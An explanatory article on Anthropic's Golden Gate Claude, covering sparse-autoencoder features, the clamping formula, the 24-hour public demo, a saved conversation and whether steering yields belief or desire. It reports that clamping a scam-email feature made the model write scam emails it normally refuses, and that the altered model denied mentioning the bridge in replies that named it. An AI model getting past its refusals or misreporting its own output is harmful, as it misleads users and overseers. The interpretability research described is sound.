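# Golden Gate Claude: whether amplifying a concept inside a language model creates belief, salience or desire

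## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and how Anthropic amplified it

Golden Gate Claude was an altered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model made by Anthropic. Anyone could talk to it for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic researchers had found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they held that pattern at a high strength whatever the user typed. The altered model brought the bridge into most of its answers and sometimes said that it was the bridge.

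Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers who built Golden Gate Claude, described the result in two ways on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork (2024) about a week later. He said that Claude "thinks it's the bridge" when the pattern is on, and shortly afterwards that it is "always thinking about" the bridge. The first description attributes a false belief to Claude, while the second concerns salience, or how readily a topic comes up, and requires no false belief. A third possibility is that the change gave the model something like a desire to talk about the bridge. Which of these fits depends a good deal on what Anthropic changed, which can be written in one line of algebra.

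### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats these steps until the reply is complete.

Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. At the bottom of the network, this vector encodes little more than which token it is. Each layer above computes a result from the current vectors, partly by pulling in information from earlier tokens, and adds it to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Halfway up, the vector is the sum of everything the layers below have contributed, and the layers above receive no other input. At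 the top, the model turns the vector for the last token into probabilities for the next one.

So a researcher who could read the residual stream midway through the network could in principle learn what the model has made of the text so far, and one who could write to it could change what the later layers work with. But the numbers in the stream are unlabeled. Batson compared looking at them to opening a box and finding thousands of flashing green lights. Researchers once hoped that each light, or artificial neuron, would stand for one thing, but this mostly proved wrong. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research, each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

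*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from two hypotheses about how a model represents concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in a vector, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. Because these directions overlap slightly, the concepts interfere with each other a little. Templeton and colleagues call themselves "pretty persuaded" that this theory is useful in practice, but concede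 that nobody has tested it very much.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the two hypotheses hold, each vector in the residual stream is a sum of a few concept directions in varying amounts. Researchers can observe only the sums and have to recover the directions from them. To try to do this, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that rewrites the model's vectors as sums of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary.

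Call the vector $\mathbf{x}$, and suppose the dictionary has $F$ features. The first layer of the SAE, the encoder, computes a strength $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ for each feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE acquires in training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, which lets a feature be completely off. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds everything up, together with a fixed offset $\mathbf{b}$:

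$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The result $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, and training adjusts all the SAE's numbers to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over many vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\right]$$

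The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty proportional to the total strength of the features. This penalty pushes the SAE to explain each token with a small number of features. Without it, the SAE could use a little of every feature on every token, and no single feature would need to mean anything in particular. The authors hope that features learned this way will also be ones a person can recognise, but nothing in the loss measures whether a human can interpret them, which the authors list among the limits of the method.

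The penalty includes the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the length of the feature's direction, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and all the directions long, without changing the reconstruction. From here on it is easiest to treat every direction as having length one and to multiply the strength by the original length, which is how Templeton and colleagues define a feature's activation.

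Anthropic's researchers took their vectors from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the production model that customers were using at the time. They used the residual stream because it is smaller than the inner workings of a layer and so takes less compute to work with. They chose the middle layer because earlier work suggested that abstract concepts tend to show up around the middle of a network. The text they ran through the model to get the vectors resembled its pretraining data, with no images and none of the human-and-assistant dialogue in which Claude normally operates.

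Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's residual stream vectors, leaving up to about a third unexplained. About 65% of the largest SAE's features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did.

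Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it appears in text, and the Golden Gate Bridge evidently appears often enough. The paper's rough rule is that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with on the order of a billion live features. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers could find features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

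### Feature 34M/31164353

The bridge feature is labeled 34M/31164353, meaning it is feature 31,164,353 in the 34-million-feature dictionary. The researchers found it after training the SAE, without having set bridges as a target, and worked out what it stood for from the text that activates it.

The passages that Templeton and colleagues print as activating the feature most strongly include a description of a huge park next to the bridge, a remark about guards who protected it, a comparison of its colour with another bridge's, and a traveller hurrying to see it before sunset. The passages share little besides their topic. They make no common claim about the bridge, and none is about the speaker being a bridge.

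To check more systematically how well the feature matched its proposed description, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activations from 0 (the description is unrelated to the text) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Text that strongly activated the feature consistently scored high, and essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Weaker activations also occurred on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, tourist attractions and monuments.

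Templeton and colleagues offer several possible explanations for why weak activations match the concept less closely, but don't choose among them. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE might separate neighbouring concepts imperfectly. Directions that are not quite perpendicular might interfere with each other. Or the label "Golden Gate Bridge" might be slightly off. They are less concerned about this because the largest activations have the most influence on what the model does.

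The feature responds to more than the bridge's English name. The researchers fed in the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The feature fired strongly in every case, and for each sentence it had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Batson said on Hard Fork that it also activates for a description of crossing the water from San Francisco to Marin County that never names the bridge. This is decent evidence that the feature tracks the bridge itself rather than a string of letters, but weaker evidence that it responds to every reference to the bridge, which the researchers say they found hard to measure.

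Each feature has a direction, and features with related meanings tend to point in similar directions. The closest neighbours of the bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, the old military post at the bridge's southern end. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are further away, and those for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, are further still. Anthropic's public summary also lists Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco, among the nearby features.

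How finely the model's activity divides into concepts also depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The smallest SAE has a general feature for popular tourist attractions that covers the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge.

In ordinary text the bridge feature doesn't come on alone. On the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", it is the most active feature, and behind it come

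- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages,
- one for phrases that involve "Golden Gate",
- one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges,
- and one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

This company matters once somebody tries to push the bridge feature by itself.

### How clamping works

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal vectors while it runs. The version that Templeton and colleagues used is clamping, which holds one feature at a fixed strength whatever the input. For the bridge feature it goes like this:

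1. Run the model normally up to the middle layer and take the vector $\mathbf{x}$ for a token.
2. Pass $\mathbf{x}$ through the SAE to get the reconstruction, $\mathrm{SAE}(\mathbf{x})$. Subtract this from $\mathbf{x}$. What remains is the error, the part of the vector that the dictionary fails to capture.
3. In the reconstruction, replace the bridge feature's strength with a chosen value $c$. Leave every other feature at the strength the encoder gave it.
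4. Add the error back in, unchanged.
5. Hand the new vector to the remaining layers and let them run as usual.
6. Do the same at every token position, for every input.

Keeping the error stops the procedure from wrecking the model. Passing on the reconstruction alone would have discarded everything the SAE misses, which could be about a third of the variance.

It also makes the net effect very simple. Write the original vector as reconstruction plus error, with the bridge feature as number $i$:

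$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j + f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathrm{error}(\mathbf{x})$$

The clamped vector $\mathbf{x}'$ is the same except for one term:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j + c\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathrm{error}(\mathbf{x})$$

Subtract the first line from the second. The offset, the error and all the other features cancel, and what remains is

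$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping only adds the bridge direction to the residual stream, multiplied by the clamped value minus the feature's current value.

On a token unrelated to the bridge, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero and the clamp adds the full $c\,\mathbf{d}_i$. On the word "Bridge" in a sentence about San Francisco, the feature is already on, so the clamp adds somewhat less. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic's follow-up study of the same model, describes the method as adding a constant in the direction of the feature. The two descriptions agree on tokens where the feature would have been off, which for this feature is nearly all of them.

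The clamp also applies to the user's words. The researchers listed this as a drawback in the follow-up, since steering can then distort how the model processes the question as well as how it answers. The clamp doesn't directly affect the layers below the middle, because they process each token before the clamp is applied. It affects them only through the text the model writes. Once the model has written a sentence about the bridge, the whole network processes that sentence as input for the next token, as it would any other sentence.

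The rest of the dictionary cancels, so the SAE contributes only a direction and a reading of the feature's current strength to the final formula. A researcher who found a good direction another way could do without the dictionary, and people had been steering models like that for some time. A common method is to take the average activation vector over texts that contain a concept, subtract the average over texts that don't, and add multiples of the difference to the model's activations.

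Templeton and colleagues tried this on seven concepts where clamping had worked, using only one or a few example texts for each. The simple difference steered about as well for two of the concepts and gave no useful steering for the other five. They note that they searched for the right strength informally, and that the older approach might do as well or better with more examples. They claim the dictionary is better mainly because it provides millions of directions at once, including ones nobody would have thought to look for.

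### How large the push is

Anthropic has not published the dimensions of Claude 3 Sonnet or the bridge feature's maximum in absolute terms, so the numbers in the following example are invented. They follow the paper's scaling, under which the average squared length of a vector equals its number of dimensions.

Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical vector has length 64, and the bridge feature's strongest activation in the SAE's training data was 20. The feature is off on the token "spaghetti" in a recipe, and we assume for simplicity that this token's vector is perpendicular to the bridge direction. Clamping the feature to ten times its maximum adds a vector of length $c = 200$ in the bridge direction. By Pythagoras, the new vector has length $\sqrt{64^2 + 200^2} \approx 210$.

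| Clamp, as a multiple of the observed maximum | Length of the added vector | Length of the result | Share of squared length that is "bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20 | 67 | 9% |
| 5× | 100 | 119 | 71% |
| 10× | 200 | 210 | 91% |
| 100× | 2,000 | 2,001 | 99.9% |

In this example, clamping the feature to ten times its maximum adds a vector about three times as long as the one holding what the model had computed about spaghetti. The clamp removes none of that original content. But most transformers rescale the combined vector to a standard length before each layer uses it. If Sonnet does too, the spaghetti content shrinks to a bit under a third of its usual size at ten times the maximum, and to about 3% at a hundred times.

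The size of the push depends on the invented maximum. If the maximum were 5 instead of 20, a tenfold clamp would add a vector of length 50, slightly shorter than the original. The push is large either way. The bridge feature is normally off on nearly all tokens, and the clamp turns it on for every token, at a level that no text in the training data produced.

### The doses in the paper

Templeton and colleagues give all their clamping strengths as multiples of the feature's maximum observed activation over the SAE's training data, and they clamped the bridge feature to 10 times that maximum. At that strength, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the exchange Anthropic publicised, it did so when a researcher asked about its physical form.

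Other features needed other doses, and the authors say that the strength it takes to get interesting behaviour varies from one feature to the next. Some of their examples:

| Feature | Clamp | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Errors in code | 3× | Produced an error message for correct code |
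| Errors in code | −5× | Gave the output that faulty code would have had without the fault |
| AI assistant | −2× | Described itself as a person |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email that it normally refuses to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

The encoder cannot output a negative strength, so the feature is never negative in ordinary use. Clamping it to a negative value pushes the vector in the opposite direction to the feature's. The researchers typically used values between −10 and 10, except for the hatred feature. Near 100 or −100, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

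Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically require clamping a feature to values outside its observed range. This is a little odd, since a strength of 1× already matches the strongest "Golden Gate Bridge" activation that any passage produced. The researchers suspect the reason is that they change only one feature at a time. A passage about the bridge also activates the features for the word "bridge", for "Golden Gate" phrases, for named bridges and for landmarks. Clamping raises only one of these features and leaves the rest at the levels set by the text, such as a recipe or a computer program, so that one feature has to produce an effect that normally comes from several.

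That seems plausible to me-free readers of the formula too, but the authors offer it as a guess and not as a finding.

The explanation fits the formula, but the paper doesn't test it. Bias in the SAE may also contribute. The penalty on feature strength makes the SAE systematically underestimate how strongly active features fire, a flaw the paper calls shrinkage, so the "observed maximum" is probably somewhat too low. The paper doesn't connect shrinkage to the amplification levels.

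Anthropic's follow-up study found that strong steering reduces a model's general ability. Its researchers steered each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology at factors between −20 and 20, and gave the model a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped steeply beyond that. To the researchers' surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features. They suggested that steering by addition may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. They did not test the bridge feature. If it behaves like the others, and if the study's factors are in the same units as the paper's, clamping it at 10 would start to reduce the model's general ability.

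### The strength of the public version

The tenfold figure comes from the paper's example and may not apply to the model that the public used. Anthropic did not disclose how strongly it clamped the feature in that model. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), gives no figure, and neither does the notice shown with the model's replies. In a chat saved by the user riceissa (2024), *golden gate claude, round 1*, the notice only warns people not to expect "reasonable" responses.

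Batson has described the setting only in words. He said on Hard Fork that the feature was high enough for the bridge to keep coming up, but not so high that the model would just repeat "bridge". He described the answers as a mixture of ordinary Claude and extra "bridgeness". This description rules out settings near 100 but few others.

A year later, in *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?, Batson said that the model was "always twenty percent thinking about" the bridge. It is unclear what the percentage measures. Elsewhere in the interview, he uses a percentage for a feature that responds to harmful requests, and there he means a share of the feature's strength in a clear-cut case. If he meant the same thing here, the bridge feature would be well inside its normal range, but according to the paper, interesting results usually need values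 outside that range, so he was most likely speaking loosely.

### How it differs from a prompt and from fine-tuning

In its announcement, Anthropic described the demonstration as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and said it had used neither of two more familiar ways to get a chatbot to talk about a bridge. One is a system prompt, text that precedes every conversation and might tell the model to pretend to be the Golden Gate Bridge. The other is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples and so changes its weights, the otherwise fixed numbers that define its layers.

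A system prompt enters the network as input tokens, like any other text, so the model can quote it or cite it to explain its own behaviour. The clamp changes the model's activations halfway through the network and adds no text to the prompt. Neither a person reading the transcript nor the model processing its own earlier replies can find anything in the conversation that explains the mentions of the bridge.

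Batson's comparison on Hard Fork was with an electric shock that makes a muscle twitch, as opposed to a request to move one's arm. For the researchers this was the attraction of the experiment: stimulating the nerve and seeing the arm move is a check that they had found the right nerve. (How much such a check establishes about a feature's meaning is a separate matter.)

Fine-tuning also differs from clamping in that it can alter weights throughout the network, and nobody chooses the alterations individually. Anthropic described the result as a new black box that tweaks the behaviour of the old one. The clamp changes no weights, so switching it off restores the original Claude 3 Sonnet. While it is on, the researchers know exactly which vector they are adding and where.

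"Surgical" fairly describes where Anthropic made the change, which was to one direction at one layer. It describes the size of the change less well, and it doesn't imply that the effects were narrow, because researchers understand the layers above the clamp no better than before. In the follow-up study, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias also raised the model's scores for age bias by 13%.

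Steering and prompting work differently inside the model, but either could lead Claude to say that it is a bridge. Kevin Roose, a host of Hard Fork, pointed out that a user could have got a very similar answer by telling a chatbot to act like the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's follow-up offers some support for this. In limited experiments on questions about immigration and abortion, prompts shifted the model's answers about as strongly and as selectively as steering did.

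## What the model said during the 24-hour public demonstration

Anthropic published its research on the bridge feature on Tuesday, 21 May 2024, as a long technical paper and a shorter summary for general readers. Nobody outside the company could talk to the altered model then. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024) quotes the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who wrote that every minute without access was "a minute wasted".

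Anthropic opened the model to the public on Thursday, 23 May. Users could reach it by clicking a Golden Gate logo on claude.ai, the company's ordinary chat site. In the announcement, Anthropic called it a research demonstration only and warned that it might behave in "unexpected—even jarring—ways". Users also saw a notice that the model was experimental and that they should not expect reasonable responses.

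Anthropic took the model down after 24 hours. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote about it on 24 May, then added an update saying that it seemed to have gone. His update and Anthropic's notice both indicate that it ran for about a day, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled in November 2024 that it ran "for a couple days" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

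### Claims about what it was

The best-known reply comes from research done before the public demonstration. Templeton and colleagues ran their steering experiments on prompts in Sonnet's normal human-and-assistant format, so the model was answering in its usual role. When asked "what is your physical form?", the model would usually answer along the lines of "I have no physical form, I am an AI model", according to Anthropic. With the feature amplified, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and said that its physical form was "the iconic bridge itself". Anthropic's summary omits two parts of this answer.

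The announcement of the public version describes something slightly weaker. It says that if a user asked the model what it imagined it looked like, it would "likely" answer that it imagined it looked like the bridge. An answer about what the model imagines need not be a claim about what it is. In a conversation described in full below, a user twice asked the public version directly who it was, and both times it answered that it was Claude.

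The difference is hard to interpret because the questions differed, the strength of the amplification may have differed too, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

### The bridge in unrelated answers

Most of the recorded behaviour is simpler. A user asked about something else, and the bridge turned up in the answer. Anthropic's announcement gives two examples. The model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when a user asked how to spend $10. It would tell a story about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day when a user asked for a love story. Both answers do what the user asked, because paying a toll is a way to spend $10 and the story is about a car that loves a bridge.

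Willison (2024) tried two requests that had even less to do with San Francisco. The first was for names for a pet pelican. The model first suggested "Golden Gate" as a name that would suit the pelican "with its striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables", which, read literally, attributes the cables to the pelican.

The second was for a really tasty recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, and Willison printed the whole answer. It is laid out as a recipe, with a title, ingredients with quantities, numbered steps and a cheerful last line. Five of the seven ingredients are plausible: flour, sugar, two kinds of chocolate chips and optional peanuts. The other two are a gallon of seawater and a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks", with other bricks listed as a substitute.

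The steps also roughly follow the order of a real recipe. The cook salts some water, mixes and shapes a dough, leaves it for 20 minutes to firm up, melts the chocolate and pours it on. But each step includes the bridge or its surroundings. Fog rolls in while the salt dissolves. The cook lays out a length of the bridge and makes bricks from the dough, then crosses above the bridge by hot air balloon or helicopter, which is supposed to help keep the bridge orange. The chocolate melts in seawater. The cook wipes away any fog before pouring the chocolate, and pedestrians can still walk across afterwards. The word "pretzel" appears in the title and introduction, but the cook never makes one, and the finished dish is a chocolate-covered Golden Gate Bridge.

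The model did more here than add a remark about the bridge to an otherwise normal answer. In the $10 example it found a use for the money that involved the bridge, which still loosely answered the user, but in the recipe the bridge replaced what Willison had asked for. Another user, posting as Jskf, complained that the amplification "breaks the model too much", so that it misread questions, and wished that Anthropic had provided a slider for the strength. The clamp acted on the users' words as well as the model's, so some misreading would not be surprising.

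### Fascination and false statements

The model also expressed feelings about the bridge. In the conversation that Issa Rice saved, it described itself as "particularly fascinated" by the bridge and later said that it would never get tired of admiring its beauty. In the love story, the affection belongs to a character, the car. The story is therefore weaker evidence about the model than its statements about itself, because writing about a character's affection does little to show that the author shares it.

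Some of its statements were false. It told Rice that it could perceive the world, and it described the day's weather and the people on the bridge as if it could see them, although the text-only chat gave it no such information. It also made false statements about the conversation, which are easier to check because its earlier replies are available.

### One conversation from start to finish

On 24 May, Issa Rice, posting as riceissa, shared a chat containing fifteen replies from the model. The user's opening message is missing. In the first reply, the model welcomes the user to the Golden Gate Bridge on a beautiful spring day, with clear views and people out walking, running, biking and taking photos.

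When Rice asked who it was, the model replied that it was Claude, an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic. It called itself "just a computer program", though one with a particular fascination for the bridge. It said it had no physical form and lived in the cloud as computer code.

Rice asked the model why it was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. It replied that, as an artificial intelligence, it had no obsession or fixation, and that its role was to provide information about notable landmarks like the bridge. It added that it did imagine the sight of the bridge and its architecture, but that it was only trying to be helpful and engaging.

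Rice then asked why it kept mentioning the bridge. The model began with "You're absolutely right" but then denied doing so, calling the impression "an illusion". It claimed that its first reply had not mentioned the bridge at all because it had "only described views of the iconic bridge", although the second sentence of that reply names the bridge. It then gave a different explanation, that it had decided to be whimsical and pretend to be in San Francisco when Rice asked who it was. It had not said it was in San Francisco in that reply. Finally, it offered to stop mentioning the bridge.

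Rice proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for its next ten responses. The model accepted, promised to do its best not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge", and suggested using some other landmarks instead. Rice said no, because the game was specifically about San Francisco and the bridge. The model then restated the rule correctly, referring to the bridge twice as it did so. Strictly speaking, both replies broke the rule, but accepting a ban without naming what is banned is difficult, and Rice let them pass.

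Rice next asked the model how it was doing. It replied that it was doing great. It said it had been a bit concerned about the low-hanging fog that morning, but the skies had cleared, and it had the invigorating feeling that comes when marine winds blow through the bay area. This is the only one of the fifteen replies that doesn't refer to the bridge, though it describes weather near the bridge.

When Rice asked again who it was, the model repeated that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, and had no physical form. But it said it could digitally recreate "the iconic San Francisco landmarks" through its software and sensors, and that it would try to say so "without mentioning the massive bridge this time". Rice said the model had lost because it had mentioned San Francisco.

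The model conceded that it "couldn't resist mentioning the famous city" and should have listened to Rice more carefully. It then said it would stop trying to avoid San Francisco and the bridge, and would be more obedient from then on. These two commitments conflicted, because it had been told to avoid both subjects.

They played again. The model said it would be extra careful not to mention the Golden Gate Bridge or even San Francisco, but named both in saying so. When asked where it was located, it said it couldn't answer because that "would involve discussing the iconic bridge". It offered a bright orange colour and churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. When Rice asked why it had mentioned San Francisco, it said it hadn't done so in this round, and named the city twice in that reply.

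Rice told the model it had lost again and tightened the rule. The model now could not mention San Francisco, even to deny being there or if Rice brought the city up. It agreed that it had lost and said that avoiding mention of the bridge, "even obliquely", was harder than it had expected. It said it would try once more and just focus on the beautiful scenery around it.

Rice asked again where it was. The model answered that it was on the Pacific coastline, amid bracing wind and salty mist, with cargo ships drifting past. It described a cloudy haze to the east and said that to the west "the iconic Golden Gate Bridge rises majestically into the air". In this reply, the speaker is near the bridge and looking at it.

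When Rice pointed out that it had mentioned the bridge, the model wrote that it was laughing heartily and that it "clearly cannot resist" mentioning the bridge, which "demands attention". It wrote that since it could not avoid the subject, it supposed it should embrace it. The transcript ends with the model writing that it had failed miserably but had made up for that with gorgeous views.

Fourteen of the fifteen replies refer to the bridge, eight of them by its full name. This count somewhat overstates the clamp's effect, because Rice kept raising the subject and any chatbot would have had to discuss it. A fairer count includes only the six saved messages in which Rice named neither the bridge nor the city. The model brought up the bridge in five of its six replies to these. Even this count overstates the effect, because the earlier conversation had already mentioned bridges many times,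 and one of the six messages was an invitation to play the game again.

### How people received it

Most of the recorded reactions are amused or affectionate. Willison called the model "absurdly fun and weird" and ended the update with "We'll miss you, Golden Gate Claude." New York Times journalist Kevin Roose wrote that companies could stop making language models now because "this is the best one". Willison (2025) still called it "the delightful Golden Gate Claude" nearly a year later, when Anthropic published follow-up research.

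Some users thought this kind of model might work as a product. Jonathan Mannhart found it "unbelievably motivating" to have a model talk excitedly about a topic, and would have liked to choose the topic. Roon wanted advanced AI in general to be like this, with strange obsessions and a voice like creaking metal or the ocean wind, while remaining extremely competent.

Mowshowitz noted that some people found it a little disturbing to confuse Claude like this. On his podcast, Lex Fridman told Amodei that people had quickly fallen in love with the model, but that its fixation on the bridge also had "a sadness" to it. Fridman didn't say which replies gave this impression. The replies that Willison and Rice saved are relentlessly cheerful, even when the model admits defeat, so the sadness doesn't come from their wording. A listener could still find it sad that such a cheerful model couldn't change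 the subject.

Amodei called the release "kind of half a joke", though one that illustrated the method. He seems to have been struck that the intervention made the model feel more human than any other version, which he attributed to its strong personality and "obsessive interests". He said we can all think of someone who is obsessed with something. He was describing the impression the model made on people, and his description would hold even if nothing inside the model resembled a human obsession.

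Interpretability researchers were less surprised than the public. One of them, Neel Nanda, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never come across steering and so found it novel that anyone could make a model obsessed with the Golden Gate. He saw Anthropic's work as different in degree from earlier steering, because it used a very large model and some unusually abstract features.

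### The words people used for it

Nearly everyone who described the model used terms from human psychology. Josh Batson gave two such descriptions in the Hard Fork episode of 31 May 2024, and the episode's listing, The New York Times' *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), contains a third. The researcher who posts as Davidad used the most explicit language of belief.

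| Who | Wording | What it suggests, taken at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Starts to "self-identify" as the bridge | A claim about itself, perhaps a belief |
| Anthropic, in its summary | "identity crisis" | Confusion about what it is |
| Anthropic, in the same summary | "effectively obsessed" | Salience, desire or both |
| Anthropic, introducing the demonstration | "focus intensely" | Salience |
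| Batson | "thinks it's the bridge" | False belief |
| Batson | "always thinking about" the bridge | Salience |
| Davidad | "believe that it's a bridge" | False belief |
| The New York Times | "obsessed" | Salience, desire or both |

Mowshowitz treats Claude's mistaken identity and its obsession as separate effects, writing that Claude thinks it is the physical bridge "and also it gets obsessed".

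"Obsessed" was the most popular word and the least definite. We say that people are obsessed with trains when they love trains and travel a long way to see them, which involves desire. We also call a thought obsessive when it keeps coming back to someone who would rather be rid of it, and then the thought is salient but not desired. Rice's transcript could support both uses, since one reply describes the model as fascinated and another describes it as unable to resist. None of these people was offering a theory of the model's mental state, but any one of their phrases gives a reader who is new to the episode an interpretation of it.

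### What is missing from the record

The surviving replies are not a random sample. People tend to share the parts of chats that made them laugh, so a dull answer that never mentioned the bridge had little chance of circulating. Anthropic chose the examples in its announcement to show what the demonstration could do. It says there that replies to "most queries" mention the bridge, but doesn't give the number of queries or the rate.

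The demonstration used a hand-picked feature. Templeton and colleagues say that they chose the bridge feature and those presented alongside it for their straightforward interpretations, and that these features are not representative of the dictionary. On 5 May, before the paper appeared, Stephen Casper, a critic of this line of research, predicted with 95% confidence that it would present cherry-picked features that looked interpretable, tested by turning them up or down. He afterwards complained of "lots of cherry-picked examples". One of the paper's authors assured Mowshowitz that they had not cherry-picked, and Mowshowitz also pointed to the 3,000 randomly chosen features that Anthropic had published. Those random features are good evidence about the dictionary as a whole, but not about how often Golden Gate Claude talked about the bridge or claimed to be one.

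The record also has few repeated trials. Rice twice asked the model who it was and got much the same answer, and twice asked where it was located and got quite different answers. But these questions came at different points in a single conversation, so the model was responding to different text each time. Testing how stable its answers were would have required asking the same opening question in many fresh conversations. Amodei said of models in general on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one can talk to a model 10,000 times and still not see some of its behaviours.

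Almost none of these replies can be compared with the unaltered model's answer to the same prompt. Anthropic printed that answer for the question about physical form, but there is none for Rice's messages. This matters a lot for some of the replies, because ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet might also have denied being obsessed with a bridge if a user had asked why it was. It might also have said "You're absolutely right" before disagreeing, and it would probably have named the forbidden topic while agreeing to avoid it. The false denials about earlier replies look more unusual, but unaltered chatbots of that period also made mistakes about their own conversations. Users also knew what they were talking to, because they had clicked on a picture of the bridge to reach it, and a question like Rice's about obsession puts the user's expectation into the prompt.

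On 23 May, anyone could have run some of these comparisons by opening ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet in a second window. This is much harder now because Anthropic has withdrawn the demonstration and Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. Outside researchers who want to play Rice's game under controlled conditions have to amplify a feature in some other model.

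## How an active concept differs from a belief or a desire

A controlled experiment on an amplified feature would settle little unless its designers knew in advance which results would point to a belief and which to a desire. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is a concept that stands for a thing. It is neither true nor false, so nobody can believe it. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is a proposition, true or false depending on who says it. A speaker can take different attitudes to this proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, fearing it or supposing it for the sake of argument. Anthropic's researchers amplified something that, on their evidence, corresponds to the concept. It is a separate question whether this also led the model to represent a proposition about the bridge and take an attitude to it.

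### From concepts to attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that finding the concepts in a network isn't enough to reveal its propositional attitudes, for two reasons. First, concepts can combine in different ways. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Second, a model can have different attitudes to the same proposition. A model that represents an earthquake as having happened is in a very different state from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

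Golden Gate Claude shows how one concept can combine with others to form different propositions about the speaker. The altered model produced versions of "I am the bridge", "I am looking at the bridge" and "I must not mention the bridge". The clamp pushes in the same direction every time, so it can't by itself explain why the model said it was the bridge in one reply and described the view in another. That difference must have come from the question, the earlier text and the random choice of tokens.

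Other experiments have come closer to editing a proposition than clamping the bridge feature does, since clamping doesn't specify a state of affairs. Chalmers describes one by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello and found patterns of activity that tracked which tile was on which square. When researchers changed a pattern from "black tile here" to "white tile here", the network made moves that suited a white tile.

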